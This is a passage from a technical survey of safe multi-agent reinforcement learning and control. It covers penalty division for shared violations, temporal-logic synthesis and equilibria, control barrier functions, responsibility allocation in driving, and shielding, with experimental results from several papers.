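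The results are still useful evidence about penalty weights. The version that put a penalty weight on the constraint was very sensitive to the weight's starting value, and the agents' coordination could collapse when that value was low. The epigraph version did well on all the tasks without tuning a starting weight. However, a strict rule against losing performance can also block useful exploration. For example, it could keep two slow corridor robots from ever trying higher speeds.

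### Dividing the penalty for a shared violation

Def-MARL can attribute each violation to an agent, but some violations come from the team as a whole. In one example from *SafeDiSTL*, three robots push a package to the right and it hits an obstacle. To get past, one robot should push upwards while the other two keep pushing right. If all three receive the same penalty, each learns that its last push was bad, even though two of the pushes were useful. The robots then make conflicting corrections, and the package stops moving.

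*SafeDiSTL* divides the penalty among the agents according to their influence. It first identifies the steps at which the violation got worse. If the package overlaps the required clearance by 0, 2, 5 and 3 centimetres at successive steps, the increases are 0, 2, 3 and 0. They add up to 5, the worst overlap in the run, which is also how far the robustness score falls below zero.

The method then uses a simulator to calculate how much a small change in each agent's action would change the robustness score of the whole run. Let $z_{i,t}$ be the size of this effect for agent $i$ at step $t$, and $\Delta c_t$ the increase in cost. With $N$ agents, agent $i$'s charge is

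$$\tilde c_{i,t} = N\,\Delta c_t\,\frac{z_{i,t}}{\sum_{j} z_{j,t}}.$$

If the cost rises by 3 centimetres and the three robots' effects are 4, 1 and 1, their assigned costs are 6, 1.5 and 1.5 centimetres. The average is still 3, so dividing the cost this way doesn't change the team's total. The weight on the constraint depends only on that total.

The formula ignores the direction of the effect, so a robot pushing hard to keep the package away from the obstacle could receive the largest charge because its action has the largest effect. The method also needs a simulator that can calculate these effects, which is difficult when robots make and break contact with objects. The researchers suggest estimating the effects from extra simulations instead.

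They compared the method with MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and MAPPO, which ignores the constraint, using six training runs for each. In the transport task, three agents pushed a package to a goal past one, two or three obstacles. A run counted as a safe success if the package reached the goal and kept its distance from every obstacle.

| Safe successes in transport | One obstacle | Two obstacles | Three obstacles |
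|---|---|---|---|
| *SafeDiSTL* | 35.6% | 16.2% | 3.5% |
| Same cost, divided equally | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 7.0% | 4.5% | 2.2% |
| MAPPO, no constraint | 8.8% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| MACPO | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The comparison with equal shares supports the deadlock argument. With one obstacle, the agents that shared the cost equally kept their distance in 74.4% of runs but reached the goal in only 0.5%. Dividing the cost according to influence raised these figures to 82.0% and 42.2%.

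Even so, none of these policies could be used as they are, because the best method failed in almost two thirds of runs with one obstacle and in more than 96% with three. With three obstacles, it kept its distance less often than MAPPO-Lagrangian (17.4% compared with 21.2%). The difference in safe successes was small compared with the variation between training runs.

In the navigation task, four agents had to pass through two gaps and reach a shared destination without losing their communication links. *SafeDiSTL* succeeded safely in 43.9% of runs, compared with 32.8% for MAPPO-Lagrangian, 4.4% for MACPO and 0.8% for MAPPO. It kept the agents connected slightly less often than MAPPO-Lagrangian, but reached the goal in 71.9% of runs, compared with 53.0%.

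In the traffic task, six outer regions controlled how many vehicles entered a shared centre, which became congested above about 8,800 vehicles. *SafeDiSTL* completed 71.4% as many trips as MAPPO, while the centre spent only 0.3% as much time above the limit. MACPO completed 47.6% and MAPPO-Lagrangian 42.5%, with similarly little congestion. But in this task, dividing the penalty equally led to slightly more trips than *SafeDiSTL*, at 78.6%, with the centre above its limit for 0.5% as long as under MAPPO. The gain in traffic therefore seems to come from penalising only new worst violations, rather than from dividing the penalty by influence.

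### Signs of trouble during training

A price that keeps moving up and down may mean that the agents are switching between an unsafe policy and an overcautious one, as the corridor robots do. If the limit is zero, the price instead keeps climbing, and the reward may suddenly collapse. Even a steady price may not be a good sign. Zhang and colleagues found that the official MAPPO-Lagrangian code changes its price so slowly that the starting value largely determines the result. A low starting price led to frequent violations and a high one to poor task performance, much as with a fixed penalty. When they made the price adjust faster, training became less stable.

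Small changes to the price update can also make the agents ignore the constraint. In the traffic task, the equal division worked well when the price changed in fixed proportion to the excess cost. But with Adam, a popular update rule that rescales each step, the team completed as many trips as MAPPO and spent as long above the limit.

Overcautious policies are easy to miss if researchers look only at violations. In one version of the navigation task, the agents stayed connected in 90.4% of runs but reached the goal while connected in only 12.0%. In the simulated corridor task of Zhang and colleagues, agents with a moderate penalty left one agent behind, and those with a heavy penalty stopped trying to reach the goals. Researchers can detect this problem by measuring the share of runs that are both safe and successful, since separate averages for safety and reward can hide it.

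Averaging can also hide violations, because the penalty stops rising once the average cost is within the limit, even if a few runs go badly wrong. Reporting the share of runs with any violation and the size of the worst violation would reveal these failures. Averages over training runs have a similar weakness. *SafeDiSTL*'s 16.2% with two obstacles has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points across six training runs, so an operator who trains one team may get a much better or worse result.

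### When the agents want different things

All of these methods assume that the agents share a reward. This is the usual assumption in the field, and *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts it as representative of earlier work. The shared reward makes the proofs possible because every agent's update raises the same quantity, so the team cannot cycle through the same policies. If the agents' interests conflict, one agent's improvement can undo another's, as when the guard and the intruder keep switching doors.

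The safety calculations also depend on cooperation. In the example of two robots driving towards each other, a gap of more than 4 metres is safe if both brake. If Robot 2 does not brake and Robot 1 can only stop, no gap is safe. Li and Azizan's safe region therefore depends on the team's joint policy, and an agent that prefers a different action can remove its safety guarantee.

Dividing penalties creates another incentive problem. In the transport task, a selfish robot could reduce its share of the penalty by staying away from the package and leaving the work to the others. Centralised training would also require rival companies to share their simulators, observations and costs, and they may have good reasons not to.

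Some guarantees exist for agents with different rewards. Jordan and colleagues' independent learners can handle competitors in a potential game, and Ding and colleagues' method handles a class of zero-sum games. Both rely on special structure that may be absent between two drivers at a merge or two companies' delivery robots. For such agents, none of the neural-network methods above guarantees both that learning converges and that the agents stay within the limits while learning.

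## Building strategies from logical specifications

Engineers can write a requirement in temporal logic and compute a strategy that meets it, instead of training agents and then counting how often they violate it. Computer scientists call this *synthesis*. A strategy is a policy that may depend on everything that has happened so far. Synthesis produces provably correct strategies even when agents have different goals, but it usually needs an exact model of the agents' moves and can require an enormous amount of computation.

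### From a requirement to a strategy

Suppose the corridor is now too narrow for two robots, which come from opposite ends. It is three cells long. Robot 1 has to get through eventually, and the robots must never be inside at the same time. With $\mathbf{G}$ for "always" and $\mathbf{F}$ for "eventually", the requirement is

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg(\text{inside}_1 \wedge \text{inside}_2)\ \wedge\ \mathbf{F}\,\text{through}_1.$$

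A program then turns the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads what happens at each step and stores only what matters for the requirement. This automaton needs three states, "under way", "done" and "failed". It switches permanently to "failed" if both robots are inside, and to "done" once Robot 1 is through.

Next, the program combines the automaton with a model of the robots' moves. Each robot is at its starting end, in one of the three cells, or already through, which gives 25 joint positions and at most 75 combined states. The combined state contains all the relevant history, so the requirement is now to reach a state marked "done".

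Finally, an algorithm works backwards from the "done" states. It marks them, then marks every state in which Robot 1 has a move that leads to a marked state whatever Robot 2 does, and repeats this second step until it finds no more states to mark. If the starting state is marked, the moves that led the algorithm to mark each state form a winning strategy for Robot 1.

For requirements that never end, such as "serve every request eventually", the automaton can give each state a number, here 1 while a request is waiting and 2 otherwise. A run meets the requirement if the largest number that recurs forever is even. If the robot ignores a request forever, only 1 recurs and the run fails. This rule, the *parity condition*, can express any requirement in the usual temporal logic.

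In theory, the main obstacle is the size of the automaton. Gutierrez, Murano and colleagues (2020), in *Equilibria for Games with Combined Qualitative and Quantitative Objectives*, translate formulas into automata by a standard method, and the number of states can grow doubly exponentially with the number of operators in the formula. The function $2^{2^n}$ is 16 for $n=2$, 65,536 for $n=4$ and more than 4 billion for $n=5$. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) point out in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* that most practical requirements are far from this worst case and that existing tools often translate them in milliseconds. The number of joint positions can be a bigger problem, since ten robots on a map of 100 cells have $10^{20}$ of them.

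### Any behaviour or rational behaviour

In the narrow corridor, the algorithm never marks the starting state. Once Robot 1 is inside, Robot 2 could always drive in from the other end, so Robot 1 has no strategy that works against everything Robot 2 might do.

That standard is right for some systems. The doctoral thesis *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2026) gives the example of a hydroelectric dam, which must not cause a flood whatever the weather. The same standard would be too strict for a self-driving car, because if all other drivers might be conspiring to kill the passenger, the best strategy is to leave the car in the garage.

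The alternative is to assume that the other agents pursue their own goals. *Rational verification* checks whether a requirement holds when the agents play an equilibrium, and *rational synthesis* looks for an equilibrium in which the requirement holds. If Robot 2 also wants to get through without meeting Robot 1, then in one equilibrium Robot 2 crosses first while Robot 1 waits, and both reach their goals.

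A requirement may hold in one equilibrium and fail in another. In the original corridor without a limit, for example, only the "both slow" equilibrium avoids near misses. An operator who programs both robots needs only one equilibrium that meets the requirement, because the operator can program the robots to play it. An operator who controls only Robot 1 should check every equilibrium that Robot 1's strategy allows.

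*On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) shows how to find equilibria when each agent either meets its goal or fails. An agent that meets its goal has no reason to deviate. For each agent that fails, the algorithm checks at every step of the planned run whether the other agents could respond to a deviation by jointly preventing that agent from ever reaching its goal. If they always could, the threat of this punishment deters every failing agent from deviating, so the run is an equilibrium.

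The cost of deciding whether some equilibrium meets a requirement depends heavily on the language of the goals:

| Agents' goals | Requirement | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|
| full temporal logic | full temporal logic | doubly exponential time |
| GR(1) | full temporal logic | polynomial memory |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | polynomial time for a fixed number of agents |
| average payoff | full temporal logic | polynomial memory |
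| average payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |

GR(1) is a restricted form of temporal logic for statements such as "if the corridor keeps becoming free, Robot 1 keeps delivering parcels". It cannot directly express "never collide", but an engineer can add a flag to the model that is set at the first collision and stays set, and require the flag to be unset infinitely often. This is possible only if no collision ever happens.

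### A logical goal first, an average payoff second

Two strategies may both meet a logical goal even though one wastes far more time or fuel. In the games that Gutierrez and colleagues studied in 2020, each agent wants first to satisfy a temporal-logic formula and then to maximise its average payoff per step. The formula takes strict priority, but all runs that satisfy it count as equally good on that goal, so the payoff often determines which run the agent prefers.

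In their example, two warehouse robots carry items from separate loading points through a shared junction to a shared exit. Each robot's first goal is to never crash and to always visit the exit before loading again. Its second goal is to load as often as possible. They give an equilibrium in which the robots pass the junction at different times and each loads once every six steps, for an average payoff of 1/6. Neither robot could do better, because the round trip takes six steps.

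The algorithm for finding such equilibria has four stages:

1. Turn each agent's formula into an automaton and combine the automata with the model.
2. For every agent and state, compute the worst result that the other agents could force on it if they all worked against it.
3. Choose one of these results as a minimum for each agent, and delete every joint move at which some agent could deviate and secure more than its minimum.
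4. Search the remaining moves for a run that eventually repeats itself and gives every agent its minimum, to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$.

In an equilibrium of this kind with tolerance $\varepsilon$, no agent can gain $\varepsilon$ or more by deviating. If $\varepsilon$ is slightly above 1/6, two robots that never move are also in equilibrium, since either would gain only 1/6 by starting work. A tolerance of zero is too strict if the definition is taken literally, because every other strategy would have to be strictly worse, and a strategy that differs only in situations that never arise earns the same.

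A designer can rule out the idle robots by also requiring that each robot keeps loading. To enforce this, the algorithm adds two dummy agents to the game. Both win if the requirement holds. If it fails, one wins when their first actions match and the other wins when they differ, so one of them can always gain by switching, and no equilibrium violates the requirement.

Gutierrez and colleagues prove that deciding whether an equilibrium exists is 2EXPTIME-complete. Doubly exponential time is always enough, and some inputs need time of that order. Unlike the NP-hardness of McMahan's budget problem, this lower bound does not depend on an unproved conjecture. Most of the running time comes from the formulas. If the designer states the goals directly as parity conditions, the problem is in NP. With a fixed number of agents, a more detailed map therefore increases the running time much less than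 a longer list of rules.

The result applies to deterministic strategies with finite memory, in a model where every joint action has one known outcome. Ranked goals are still manageable in some two-player games where chance also affects the outcome. In 2020 Krishnendu Chatterjee and three colleagues studied stochastic games in which one player ranks several goals, each to reach or avoid certain states, and the opponent tries to prevent them. The players take turns, so they cannot keep switching endlessly as the guard and the intruder do. The best strategies need no randomisation and no memory beyond which goals the player has already met or lost.

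### Leaving choices open until the robot moves

Agents can obey a safety rule perfectly and still fail at their task. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (Schweppe and Schmuck, 2025) gives two examples. A car that only avoids collisions may miss its motorway exit because it doesn't push into the right-hand lane in time. Two warehouse robots with the same single aim may keep giving way to each other and never reach their destinations.

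The requirement therefore has to include progress, but a strategy that fixes every move in advance would be too rigid in traffic. Schweppe and Schmuck instead compute a *strategy template*, which restricts the robot's actions in three ways:

- The robot must never take certain actions.
- It may take certain other actions only finitely often.
- If it keeps returning to a situation that offers a particular group of actions, it must keep taking at least one of them.

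Every strategy that follows the template meets the requirement. For the warehouse, a template could forbid a robot from entering an occupied aisle, let it back away only finitely many times, and require it to move forward infinitely often if its way is clear infinitely often. The last two restrictions would prevent the robots from yielding to each other forever.

A second layer chooses among the permitted actions while the robot is moving. It lists the other agents' possible intentions, estimates the probability of each from their movements, and finds a generalised Nash equilibrium of a single game with shared constraints that covers them all. The robot must use the same controls for every possibility until the time when it expects to know the others' intentions. The second layer assumes that the other agents act rationally, whereas the template allows for any behaviour consistent with its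 assumptions.

They tested this on a TurtleBot4, a small wheeled robot, which recomputed its plan 20 times a second. An operator asked it to enter region 1, which it must never share with a second robot. The second robot entered region 1 after 12 seconds and left after 25. Without the second layer, the TurtleBot4 drove straight into region 1 and broke the rule as soon as the other robot arrived. With the second layer, it anticipated the other robot's arrival and headed for region 2, where it could ask that robot to leave. It also reached region 1 faster after the other robot left.

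In a simulation of overtaking on a three-lane motorway, a slow car was ahead and a fast car was about to move into the middle lane. An ordinary predictive controller that planned 10 steps ahead pulled out in front of the fast car and forced it to brake. The same controller planning 25 steps ahead also failed to anticipate the fast car's lane change, but had time to take evasive action. With either planning length, the new controller stayed in its lane until the fast car had passed.

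The approach depends on solving these games quickly. With a planning length of 30 steps, the new solver took an average of 0.039 seconds for a merge of three cars and 0.008 seconds for a car and a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The next fastest solver took 0.408 and 1.744 seconds. A robot that makes 20 plans a second has 0.05 seconds for each. The merge times had a standard deviation of 0.019 seconds, so some merge plans would probably have exceeded that limit.

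Both experiments show single scenarios and report no violation rate over repeated runs. The logical guarantee also becomes weaker when the strategy runs on the robot. The requirement in the robot example has the form "if the other robot always leaves region 1 when asked, then follow these rules". If the other robot ignores even one request, the formula is true whatever the TurtleBot4 does. The second layer's solver also turns constraints into penalties, and the layer activates some safety constraints only when it is confident enough about the situation. A wrong guess about the other robot's intention could therefore leave a constraint switched off when it is needed.

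### Learning without a model

In Adalat and colleagues' method, agents learn by trial and error over episodes of limited length, so they don't need a model. Each agent's requirement combines a temporal-logic goal with a minimum probability, such as "with probability at least 0.8, collect an apple and never get zapped".

For each agent, an automaton tracks the episode and gives a reward of 1 at the end if the agent has met its goal and 0 otherwise. The average reward then equals the probability of meeting the goal, so standard learning methods can maximise it. The agent also observes its automaton's state, which shows its progress towards the goal.

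Discounting can distort this reward when episodes end early. In one of the games, which lasts 256 steps, a discount factor of 0.99 would reduce the value of a success at the last step to less than 8% of an immediate one, so an agent might prefer a fast but less reliable strategy. To keep the error below 0.01, the discount factor would have to be at least 0.99996. The experiments used 0.99 or no discounting, depending on the game.

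A reward that comes only at the end also slows learning. Some versions therefore replay each recorded episode as if the agent had started at a different stage of its task, and recompute the reward. The agent can then learn about several stages from one episode.

Agents can be in equilibrium and still miss their required probabilities, or meet them without being in equilibrium, so Adalat and colleagues check the two properties separately. To check the requirement, they play 1,000 new episodes with the policies from each of five training runs and compute a confidence interval for the probability of success. They certify the requirement only if the lower end of the interval reaches the required probability. To check the equilibrium, they take each agent in turn, train it further while the others stay frozen, and measure how much its success rate rises. If these gains add up to more than 0.05,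 they train the whole team for up to 25% longer.

They tested the method on eight games. In the pursuit games, a guard tries to keep intruders from a goal, and in the capture games it tries to catch them. In Coins, each agent has to collect its own colour before the other colour. In Stag Hunt, the agents have to coordinate on the same action. In Commons Harvest, they pick apples and can zap each other, and in Territory they race to make the first claim. The table gives success rates, with the required probability in brackets, for the agent the researchers selected as most successful and for the least successful of the others.

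| Game | Selected agent | Least successful other agent | Estimated total gain from deviating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit, two agents | 0.979 (0.1) | 0.020 (0.75) | 0.000 |
| Capture, two agents | 1.000 (0.5) | 0.000 (0.3) | 0.000 |
| Pursuit, three agents | 0.975 (0.1) | 0.011 (0.5) | 0.008 |
| Capture, three agents | 0.969 (0.8) | 0.030 (0.05) | 0.002 |
| Coins | 0.503 (0.4) | 0.507 (0.4) | 0.044 |
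| Stag Hunt | 1.000 (0.9) | 1.000 (0.9) | 0.000 |
| Commons Harvest | 0.817 (0.8) | 0.001 (0.3) | 0.206 |
| Territory | 0.923 (0.25) | 0.054 (0.2) | 0.031 |

The selected agents did well, but in six of the eight games at least one other agent missed its required probability. This is consistent with the method's stated aim of finding an equilibrium that satisfies one selected agent, but it makes the method a poor fit for a fleet in which every robot has to meet its safety requirement.

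Commons Harvest shows how much the two checks add. The selected agent averaged 0.817, above the required 0.8, but the interval runs from 0.774 to 0.860, so the average does not certify that the agent meets the requirement. Three of the five training runs passed individually. The estimated gain of 0.206 is the total for four agents. Even split equally, it would give each agent slightly more than 0.05, the researchers' tolerance for a single agent. Two of the four agents almost never collected an apple without getting zapped.

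In the two-agent capture game, the guard could not meet its required success rate of 0.3. Adalat and colleagues calculated that a guard can secure only about 0.13 against the best evasion, so it can reach at most 0.18 in any equilibrium with a tolerance of 0.05.

The same calculation shows that the equilibrium check can miss a gain from deviating. The trained guard never caught the intruder, although the right strategy would have succeeded about 13% of the time whatever the intruder did. The policies were therefore not within 0.05 of an equilibrium, at least if the guard may use any strategy. The check still found no gain because the extra training failed to find the better strategy. This game is a clear example of Adalat and colleagues' warning that a small estimated gain does not prove stability.

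The convergence proof applies to Nash-Q, a method that keeps a table of values and solves a small game in every state. The proof requires, among other things, that small errors in the table do not cause jumps in the value of the selected equilibrium. Nash-Q finished only on Stag Hunt, which has two actions per agent and 20 rounds, and hit the 96-hour time limit on the other seven games. The results for those seven games come from methods with no general guarantee of reaching an equilibrium.

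Nash-Q also selects the equilibrium with the highest total success probability, so even a converged solution may satisfy fewer requirements than another equilibrium would.

### When assuming rational agents misleads

Both robots in the narrow corridor could also wait at their ends forever. If each threatens to drive in when the other enters, neither can gain by entering alone, so waiting is a Nash equilibrium. But the threat makes little sense, because a robot that carried it out would break its own rule when it could have let the other pass and then crossed safely.

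Brice explains how *subgame-perfect equilibria* exclude such empty threats. In these equilibria, the agents' plans must form an equilibrium after every possible sequence of moves, including unplanned ones. Once Robot 1 is inside, Robot 2 does best to wait, so Robot 1 can enter and the deadlock disappears.

The usual test accepts a strategy if the requirement holds for every rational response of the other agents. Under this stricter idea of rationality, there may be no rational response, and the strategy then passes automatically. Brice calls this the temptation of chaos and gives a game in which the agent under test always receives 0, yet passes a test for receiving more than 1. A designer who optimised for such a test could end up with a strategy that makes the other agents' behaviour unpredictable instead of safe.

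The thesis proposes checking the responses that are as close to rational as possible. In the example, those are the responses from which no agent can gain more than 1 by deviating, and the corrected test gives the true payoff of 0. Among the games with known outcomes that the thesis compares, this problem occurs only in those with average payoffs, and only when rationality means subgame perfection. But average payoffs are a natural way to measure deliveries per hour or fuel per trip.

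Battery limits can be modelled as an *energy game*, in which each agent must keep a running total, such as its charge, from falling below zero. Brice proves that no algorithm can decide for every such game whether it has an equilibrium with payoffs in a given range. For subgame-perfect equilibria, this is true even with two agents. McMahan's budget problems avoid this difficulty because they end after a fixed number of steps, so an engineer who wants a definite answer may have to plan for a fixed period, such as one shift, at a time.

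An ordinary equilibrium also covers only deviations by one agent at a time, but two companies' robots might cooperate against a third company's. Brice suggests *strong secure equilibria* for agents that don't trust each other. In these equilibria, no group can harm an outsider without harming one of its own members.

None of these definitions helps if the designer is wrong about what the other agents want. Rational verification takes every agent's goal as an input, and nobody has written down the goals of human drivers. It therefore seems safer to rely on the other agents' rationality only for progress, and to require safety against any behaviour that a few explicit assumptions allow. In the narrow corridor, one such assumption would be that Robot 2 never enters when it is occupied. Robot 1 can watch for violations while crossing, and back out if Robot 2 appears at the other end.

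## Safety filters while the agents run

Robot 2 may enter an occupied corridor despite the rule, and a trained policy may propose a dangerous move in a situation that was not in its training. A *safety filter* checks each proposed action while the system runs and replaces the unsafe ones. The two main kinds are the *control barrier function*, which limits how fast a safety margin may shrink, and the *shield*, which allows only actions after which, according to a formal model, the agents can stay safe.

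### Limiting how fast a margin shrinks

As before, $h(x)$ is the safety margin in state $x$. Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, start from the standard condition on the agents' actions:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha\big(h(x)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. A large margin may shrink quickly, a small one only slowly, and a margin of zero may not shrink at all. The function $h$ is a control barrier function if every safe state offers some action that meets the condition. The filter then picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one.

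Suppose two robots approach each other head-on. They are 6 metres apart and must stay at least 2 metres apart, so the margin is 4 metres. The operator lets it shrink by at most half its size per second. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the robots' speeds towards each other, the condition is

$$v_1 + v_2 \le \frac{h}{2},$$

so their closing speed may be at most 2 metres per second at first. Each robot would like to drive at its top speed of 1.5, which makes 3 in total, so between them they have to give up 1.

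If the robots always use the whole allowance and the filter adjusts their speeds continuously, the margin after $t$ seconds is $4e^{-t/2}$ metres, which never reaches zero. If they held their initial speeds instead, they would use up the whole margin in 2 seconds.

### Dividing the duty to slow down

The condition limits only the sum of the two speeds. The table compares splitting the duty equally with giving all of it to Robot 1. Speeds are in metres per second, and a negative speed means reversing.

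| Time (seconds) | Margin (metres) | Equal split: each robot | Full duty: Robot 1 | Full duty: Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.47 | 0.37 | −0.76 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.14 | −1.23 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.02 | −1.46 | 1.50 |

With an equal split, both robots slow towards a halt after driving almost 2 metres each, and neither passes. The filter is working correctly, because its condition contains nothing about progress. With the full duty, Robot 1 starts to reverse after about 0.6 seconds and Robot 2 follows it out of the corridor. This needs free space behind Robot 1, so if a third robot is waiting there, Robot 2 has to stop as well.

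Cosner and colleagues give each agent its own condition, so that no central controller has to set the speeds. Each gets an equal share of the allowance, minus a responsibility term $\gamma_i$. For the two robots this becomes

$$v_i \le \frac{h}{4} - \gamma_i, \qquad \gamma_1 + \gamma_2 \ge 0.$$

A positive $\gamma_i$ means that robot $i$ takes more than an equal share of the duty. Adding the two conditions gives the original condition, so the pair stays safe if both robots comply. In the table, Robot 1's full duty corresponds to $\gamma_1 = 0.5$ and $\gamma_2 = -0.5$ at the start.

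### When the other robot pushes ahead

Suppose Robot 2's owner switches its filter off and it drives at 1.5 metres per second throughout. If Robot 1 keeps to its equal share, the gap falls below 2 metres after about 2 seconds. Robot 1 could prevent this by measuring Robot 2's actual speed and compensating, which means reversing as in the last two columns of the table. Robot 2 would then get through the corridor at top speed by pushing ahead, but would get stuck if it shared the duty. This is like the merging drivers' problem, except that one driver has announced in advance that it will yield. A filter that protects Robot 1 against any behaviour therefore also rewards Robot 2 for behaving badly.

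A more cautious filter would assume at every moment that the other robot may be driving at top speed. If both robots used this filter, each would limit its speed to $h/2 - 1.5$, and they would stop 5 metres apart. This deadlock is worse than the previous one, and Robot 2 could still gain by switching its filter off.

Robot 1's filter cannot solve this, because it controls only one of the robots. A company that owns both can decide in advance which robot goes first, for instance by making whichever entered second reverse. Separate owners would need a penalty large enough to deter each from breaking its share of the safety constraint, and a way to establish who broke it.

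### Written rules for driving

The rules called *responsibility-sensitive safety*, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017, try to settle who is at fault in traffic. A driver must not hit the car in front or cut in recklessly, must take care where the view is limited, and must avoid a crash if that is possible without causing another. Right of way is something others give, so a driver may not insist on it by force. Each rule becomes a calculation. For a car following another, let $v_r$ and $v_f$ be the rear and front cars' speeds, $\rho$ the rear car's response time and $a$ its highest acceleration during that time. If the rear car then brakes at $b_r$ or harder, and the front car brakes at $b_f$ at most, the required gap is

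$$v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f},$$

or zero if this is negative. Take two cars at 20 metres per second with $\rho = 0.5$ seconds, $a = 2$, $b_r = 4$ and $b_f = 8$ metres per second squared. The gap is about 40 metres. If the designer assumes that the front car cannot brake harder than 6, it drops to 32. The guarantee is therefore only as good as a handful of chosen numbers.

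Cosner and colleagues object that these rules, like several other certified methods, rely on worst-case or static assumptions about other drivers that do not hold in practice. The rules are not fully worst-case, though, because they do not guarantee that a car hemmed in on all sides can avoid a neighbour that swerves into it. Fixed assumptions are also easier to audit, and the engineering body IEEE published a standard on such assumptions in 2022.

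The rules do not remove the incentive to cut in, because the car behind still has to brake. They can be used afterwards to decide who was at fault, but whether that deters anyone depends on police and insurers.

### Learning the division from drivers

Cosner and colleagues instead learn $\gamma_i$ from how people drive. They trained a neural network on recordings from Boston, assuming that the recorded drivers met their own safety conditions under some division of responsibility. The recordings don't show whether a driver slowed down because safety required it or because they wanted to. The method therefore selects the largest responsibilities that fit the recordings, which is more a convention than a finding about the drivers.

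The learned values look sensible. A following car carries more responsibility than the one in front, and a car stopped at an intersection must yield to one already crossing. But the recordings did not include lane directions, so the researchers left out pairs of cars whose headings differed by more than 100 degrees, which excludes head-on encounters.

They then tested three filters on a simulated car whose controller they had made deliberately aggressive, in 120 scenarios of 10 seconds each.

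| Filter | Safety violations | Time off the road | Distance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 0.83% | 1.48% | 290 |
| Equal split | 2.50% | 0.59% | 309 |
| Learned split | 0.83% | 0.54% | 308 |

The learned split seems to combine the safety of the first filter with the progress of the second, but the safety comparison depends on a difference of only two runs: one in 120 (0.83%) against three in 120 (2.5%). The 6% loss of distance under the worst-case filter is better evidence that worst-case assumptions reduce progress, although this filter was not the 2017 rule set.

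Cosner and colleagues also used the learned values to assign blame in two recorded crashes. In the second, one car turned onto a road in front of another. They concluded that the turning car had been irresponsible but the other was ultimately culpable because it kept accelerating. They call this one of many possible interpretations. A court would need a firmer basis for assigning blame, because this judgment depends on what the network learned from other people's driving.

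A follow-up, *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (2024), defines responsibility as an agent's willingness to depart from its preferred action. Remy, Chang and Leung (2026), in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, build on this with a filter that weights each agent's departure. A larger weight means less responsibility, the reverse of Cosner and colleagues' convention. If the head-on robots have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the first gives up 0.2 metres per second and the second 0.8, ignoring the filter's smoothing terms. An owner who could choose its own robot's weight would choose a high one, much as the chargers gain by exaggerating their costs.

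Remy and colleagues learn a probability for each split, because in many encounters either party might yield. In their simulated corridor, the split was 0.8 to 0.2 half the time and the reverse otherwise, and the model recovered both. This describes people well, but it would be dangerous for robots to draw their splits separately. They would disagree half the time, and in half of those cases both would drive at 1.3 metres per second, so their closing speed of 2.6 would break the limit of 2. To agree on a split, they would need a shared signal here too.

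On five minutes of recordings from a real intersection, the model's predictions one second ahead were off by 0.18 to 0.22 metres on average, depending on the version. Assuming that every car heads for its desired speed gave an error of 0.41 metres, and a similar network without the filter had an error of 0.14 metres. So responsibility explains part of what drivers do, but the model with the filter is somewhat less accurate than the one without it. Each prediction also took almost half a second, which is slow for a car that has to react to it.

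### Shields for several agents

The algorithm that builds a shield works backward, as in synthesis. It starts with every state that meets the safety requirement, then deletes each state from which no joint action by the agents is certain to lead to a remaining state. It repeats this until there is nothing left to delete. The shield permits an action if it keeps the agents in the remaining states. Koenighofer et al. (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish shields that restrict an agent's options before it chooses from those that replace an unsafe choice afterwards.

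ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, first gave one central shield control over all agents. It checks the joint action and, if that is unsafe, changes as few agents' actions as possible. On four grid maps with two agents, the shielded agents never collided, while the same learning method without the shield still led to collisions on every map after 1,000 training episodes. When a higher collision penalty was used instead of a shield, independent learners kept colliding, and on two maps they stopped trying to reach their targets.

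The researchers could not build central shields for more than two agents on these maps, because the calculation grows exponentially with the number of agents. They therefore divided the map into blocks, each with its own shield, and an agent has to ask permission to cross from one block to the next. In two tasks with four agents, this prevented all collisions during 20,000 training episodes. Without shields, there were 207 collisions in one task and 14,419 in the other. But *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that agents get stuck at the borders between blocks, where a shield may reject a safe move because it has no information about the next block. That paper instead uses shields that merge and split as the agents move.

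Both designs need communication while the agents run. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) splits a central shield into one for each agent so the agents don't need to communicate. This works only if every agent can work out the same description of the situation, such as the robots' relative positions, and can tell which state the shield moves to next without seeing the others' actions. Every combination of individually permitted actions must also be safe.

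In the original corridor with a ban on all near misses, a central shield forbids only "both fast". Separate shields can't forbid only that combination, because if each robot may go fast, both may. The algorithm starts from one safe joint action, say "both slow", and tries to add one robot's options at a time. It can let Robot 1 go fast because Robot 2 is still limited to slow, but it then can't let Robot 2 go fast, because that would allow "both fast". Robot 1 gets what Melcer and colleagues call right of way.

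In grid tests by Melcer and colleagues, two agents with five actions each had 25 joint actions. The central shield allowed an average of 23.3 of these, and the separate shields allowed 22.1. The small average difference is slightly misleading because the separate shields are stricter exactly where the agents are close together. On most maps, agents did about equally well with either type of shield, but on one map with random starting positions, they scored 80.3 with separate shields and 88.4 with the central shield, a difference of more than two standard errors. Melcer and colleagues also report that several early versions of their environment model had subtle but serious bugs. A shield proves safety only for its model, so a bug in the model can let the robots act unsafely.

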